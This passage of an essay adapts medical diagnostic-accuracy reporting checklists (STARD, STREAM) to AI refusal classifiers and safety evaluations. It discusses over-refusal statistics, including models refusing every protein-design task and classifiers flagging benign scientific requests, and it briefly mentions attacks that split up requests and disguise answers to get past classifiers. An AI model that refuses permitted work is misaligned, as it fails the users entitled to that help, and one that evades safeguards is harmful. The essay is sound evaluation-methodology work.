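| Cross tabulation | No | No | Reader can rebuild it | Reader can rebuild it |
| Intervals | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adverse events | No | Acknowledges frustration | Argued, not measured | No |
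| Random-traffic false-positive rate | Flag rate without labels | Relative fall in fallbacks | No | Yes, on real users' prompts |
| Benign-task results | No | No | No | No |
| Precision over a range | No | No | No | No |
| Adaptive testing | Yes, with hours | Mentioned, no results | No | No |

The classifier paper explains the attackers' rewards, the grading and what counted as a success, but it gives much less detail about ordinary users. Its main result for users is a flag rate of 0.05%, which its conclusion treats as a false-positive rate even though nobody labeled the traffic. If nearly all traffic is benign, the overall false-positive rate still can't be noticeably higher than 0.05%, because false alarms can't outnumber flags.

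The missing breakdown is a bigger problem. Cunningham and colleagues say that their probe, a first-stage check that uses little compute, flagged more benign scientific requests than a separate classifier did, but they don't say how many more. The probe contributes 55% of the final score on requests that reach the second stage, so a chemist would want to know the size of that difference more than any other figure in the paper.

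Checking smaller reporting items also reveals issues. In the main text, the 0.05% comes from a month of traffic, but an appendix describes the refusal rates as coming from the first week after deployment, so the period is unclear. In one experiment, the researchers chose the weights for combining two classifiers by minimizing successful attacks on the test set, which favors the combination. They disclose this and add that equal weights were nearly as good for the probe and the small classifier, so readers can see that the choice probably didn't matter much there.

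Anthropic acknowledges in its announcement that some false positives remain, but the body of the post gives only one measurement, the 85% fall in biology-related fallbacks. The post would have been much more informative with one more sentence, such as this one with invented numbers: "Of 10,000 benign biology requests, the old classifier flagged 8,000 and the new one flags 1,200; of 500 harmful requests, the old one flagged 495 and the new one flags 492." A sentence like this is short enough for a product announcement and lets readers judge whether the classifier improved.

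RefusalBench comes closest to a STARD report. Weidener and colleagues fixed the prompts and planned their tests before running any model, quote the standing instruction in full, and account for all 13,395 planned trials, including six lost to timeouts. They also disclose that they had to replace two judges in a follow-up experiment, and that one replacement gave the label "non-responsive" to 58% of the answers it read, including long technical ones. They stopped counting that label as a refusal in that experiment and published the data needed to check the original definition. Changing a definition after seeing the results would normally be suspect, but here readers can see why the researchers did it and what difference it made.

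The benchmark's main gap is in the reference standard. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that independent experts would have to judge which borderline requests the models should have refused. They also acknowledge that they didn't test how the models respond to deliberate attacks.

Tehabsim and colleagues handle thresholds best. They check each threshold on benign prompts that they didn't use to set it, and they identify the exact software version. Their results show how often the detectors would interrupt typical users. They also name OR-Bench as a difficult control group but don't report a false-positive rate for it, so readers can't tell how often the detectors would interrupt someone whose ordinary questions look suspicious.

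None of the four measured harm to people who were wrongly refused, or success on whole benign tasks. Weidener and colleagues argue that one refusal can end an automated research project, and cite another benchmark in which three of six models refused every protein-design task. But each of their own prompts asks for a single answer, so they couldn't measure how often a refusal would end a project.

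### Whether checklists improve reporting

Bossuyt and colleagues summarize several evaluations of the original 2003 version of STARD that found an average gain of 1.4 reported items per study (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.2). They call the situation "far from optimal".

Later comparisons found similar results. *Has the quality of reporting improved* compared studies in the journal *Radiology* from before and after it made STARD mandatory. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* compared two years of *European Radiology*, which endorses STARD without requiring it. *Quality of reporting in cardiac MRI, CT and SPECT diagnostic accuracy studies* compared studies of three kinds of heart scan from before and after STARD appeared.

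| Studies | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Radiology* | Median items reported, of 29 | 18.0 | 19.5 |
| *European Radiology*, 2015 and 2019 | Studies with a cross tabulation | 9.5% | 19.4% |
| *European Radiology*, 2015 and 2019 | Studies with a flow diagram | 21.4% | 50.0% |
| Heart MRI | Adherence to STARD | 65.3% | 74.1% |
| Heart CT | Adherence to STARD | 61.6% | 79.0% |
| Heart SPECT | Adherence to STARD | 71.9% | 71.5% |

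Before-and-after comparisons can't show that the checklist caused the change, because reporting might have improved anyway. The heart study has somewhat better evidence. After adjustment for the journals' impact factors, adherence was flat before 2003 and then rose by about 1.5 percentage points a year. That timing fits an effect of STARD, although other reforms in medical publishing could also explain it. The lack of any change in SPECT studies counts against a strong effect, as does the finding that a journal's impact factor predicted reporting quality better than whether its instructions mentioned STARD.

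Authors also don't always use a checklist that has been endorsed. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* examined 74 studies of bedside ultrasound in acute care. The studies reported an average of 19.7 of 30 items, but only five included a statement that they had followed STARD. The reviewers agreed only moderately on which items a study had reported (kappa 0.54), so a difference of one item between two groups of studies may not mean much.

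The items authors skip tend to be the ones that matter most for refusals. Even after *Radiology* made the STARD checklist mandatory, reporting of thresholds set in advance, indeterminate and missing results, sample size calculations and cross tabulations still needed improvement. *The quality of reporting of primary test accuracy studies* reviewed 300 studies in obstetrics and gynecology, and fewer than half adequately reported blinding, tabulated results or adverse events. More than 80% of those studies were published before STARD, so the findings help explain why medicine adopted a checklist but don't show that it failed.

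AI companies publish most of their safety results themselves, without a journal editor who can send a paper back. A voluntary checklist would therefore probably have less effect than in medicine, at least until customers or regulators ask for it. If a company is willing to report only a few items, it should start with a cross tabulation that separates benign look-alikes from ordinary requests. Readers can use that table to calculate both error rates, their confidence intervals, and precision at any assumed prevalence.

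### STREAM, a checklist for AI model reports

AI researchers already have a reporting checklist for tests of dangerous abilities. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting a model's results on chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. They note that such tests are a key component of companies' safety policies and of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

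STREAM overlaps with STARD on sample size, grading, uncertainty and the exact version tested. It has no item for a false-positive rate because every question in a test of ability measures whether the model can do something dangerous, which leaves no benign cases in which to count false positives. It does cover which safeguards were active during the test. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a low score means that the model lacks the knowledge or that it refused to answer.

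Some of STREAM's criteria would be worth adding to an evaluation of refusals. One is an example question with a sample answer, which would help readers see what an evaluator means by "borderline". Others cover what result would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed about the interpretation.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the tests, two of them judged each criterion independently before all three discussed the results. They also invited the companies to object. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by one or more reports, and the other seven were met by none. Individual tests met fewer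 criteria. The best-described test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best in the Claude report met 11 of 23.

These reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so the results are a baseline and can't show whether STREAM works. They do show that companies could improve their reporting by copying one another. The Gemini report gave confidence intervals for a virology test but no human scores for comparison, while the other two reports gave human scores but no labeled intervals.

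Reed and colleagues also show how a small change to a test can alter its conclusion. OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. When the test's developer had the models pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Readers of OpenAI's report could reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better at virology. The severity item matters because two classifiers might likewise look equally good on blunt requests even if one is better at catching subtler ones.

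### Reporting without helping attackers

Publishing everything on the checklist could help attackers. Tehabsim and colleagues found a family of attacks that one detector almost never caught on one model. That finding is useful in a research paper about public detectors, but a company that published the same result about a live product would be telling attackers which method to use.

Confidential review is part of the answer. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from that body. A developer could publish its average sensitivity and let the reviewer confirm that no category falls below an agreed minimum. The statement will add little unless the reviewer has real access and is free to say that the evidence is weak.

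Developers can also publish a hash of each secret prompt, which is a short code calculated from the text that changes if even one letter does. Weidener and colleagues did this for their 15 should-refuse prompts. Anyone who later gets the prompts through an approved channel can check that they are the ones the researchers used. A hash doesn't show that a prompt was a good test. Someone who guesses the exact wording can also use the hash to confirm the guess, unless the developers added a secret random string to the prompt before hashing it.

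A developer can also report error rates without disclosing the threshold. It can state that its classifier flags 0.1% of benign requests, and that it chose the threshold before the test, but withhold the cut-off score of 0.83. Outsiders can't interpret that number unless they can see the scores.

The benign side of the checklist is mostly safe to publish. Knowing that a classifier interrupts 5% of nurses' questions doesn't help someone build a weapon. Very fine categories could be a problem, since a table showing that the classifier never flags veterinarians might encourage attackers to pose as veterinarians. Reporting rates for broader groups would avoid this and still give nurses and chemists a rough idea of what to expect. Attackers can also learn a lot by sending requests and seeing which ones get through, so keeping the rates secret offers less protection than it might seem.

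### Complete reports of flawed studies

An evaluation can report every item and still be badly designed, like the cake-recipe study described earlier. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM covers reporting and not the quality of the tests, which is the same limit STARD has. A checklist still helps readers find the flaws in a badly designed study.

*Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) follows STARD-AI in its test of three AI models on 339 biopsy slides from 185 patients in the Kurdistan region of Iraq. The paper describes each pathologist's experience and states that the pathologists couldn't see one another's grades or the AI's. The researchers defined the most serious errors in advance and report that every slide gave a usable result. They acknowledge that they used every eligible case instead of calculating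 a sample size.

Their description also shows that the search for patients began with pathology reports that mentioned prostate cancer. If the hospital's reports on clearly benign biopsies didn't mention it, those patients would be missing, and the measured specificities of 85% to 95% might not hold in ordinary practice. The researchers consider the sample representative, and they may be right, but readers can question it because the paper describes how patients were found.

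A completed checklist can make a weak study look respectable. A total score would make this worse, because it gives a funding statement the same weight as the cross tabulation. A developer could leave out the benign look-alikes and still advertise a score of 29 out of 30. It is better to publish the answer to each item without a total and let reviewers judge the study's quality with a tool such as QUADAS.

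### Accuracy and prevented harm

The most serious objection is that accurate refusals may not prevent harm. A classifier could flag every harmful request and still prevent no harm if every refused user got the same answer from a search engine or another company's model. Many of those users might also never have acted on the answer.

Ho and colleagues make this distinction for systems that detect faked voices and faces. They use the term consequential validity for whether correct detection reduces harm. In their proposal, a defense gets credit for stopping a fraud only if it acts before the victim sends the money. In one of their examples, an employee stopped an impersonator by asking a question that only the real executive could answer, so the protection didn't depend on identifying the fake voice.

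Refusals have one advantage over warning systems, because they block an answer without relying on a person to notice and believe a warning. It is much harder to observe whether the person refused then gives up, rewords the request or goes elsewhere, and all three look the same in a cross tabulation.

Accuracy can also understate a defense's usefulness, because an attack that gets past it may not give the attacker the model's full ability. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that split up a request and disguise the answer. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 49% under one attack and 32% under the other. Someone who got past the classifiers with either attack would therefore have received considerably less accurate answers.

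A direct way to measure prevented harm is a human uplift study, which tests how much an AI model helps people compared with what they could already use. An evaluator could randomly assign people to three groups and give them all a harmless task that needs the same skills as a dangerous one. The defense would have to treat the stand-in task as if it were dangerous. Suppose these were the results:

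| Group | Share completing the task |
|---|---|
| Internet, including other companies' models | 20% |
| Internet and the model without its defense | 50% |
| Internet and the model with its defense | 26% |

The unguarded model adds 30 percentage points and the guarded model adds 6, so the defense removes 80% of the added help. This comparison accounts for rewording, partial answers and help from other sources, which sensitivity leaves out. It would also be expensive, because even with 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 24-point difference between the guarded and unguarded models would run from about 11 to 37 points.

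Even this trial would measure only what people can do with the model's help. A developer would still have to use other evidence, such as crime statistics or intelligence reports, to estimate how many of them would try to hurt anyone. The trial would also need a different checklist, since STARD covers accuracy studies and medical researchers report randomized trials under a separate guideline, CONSORT.
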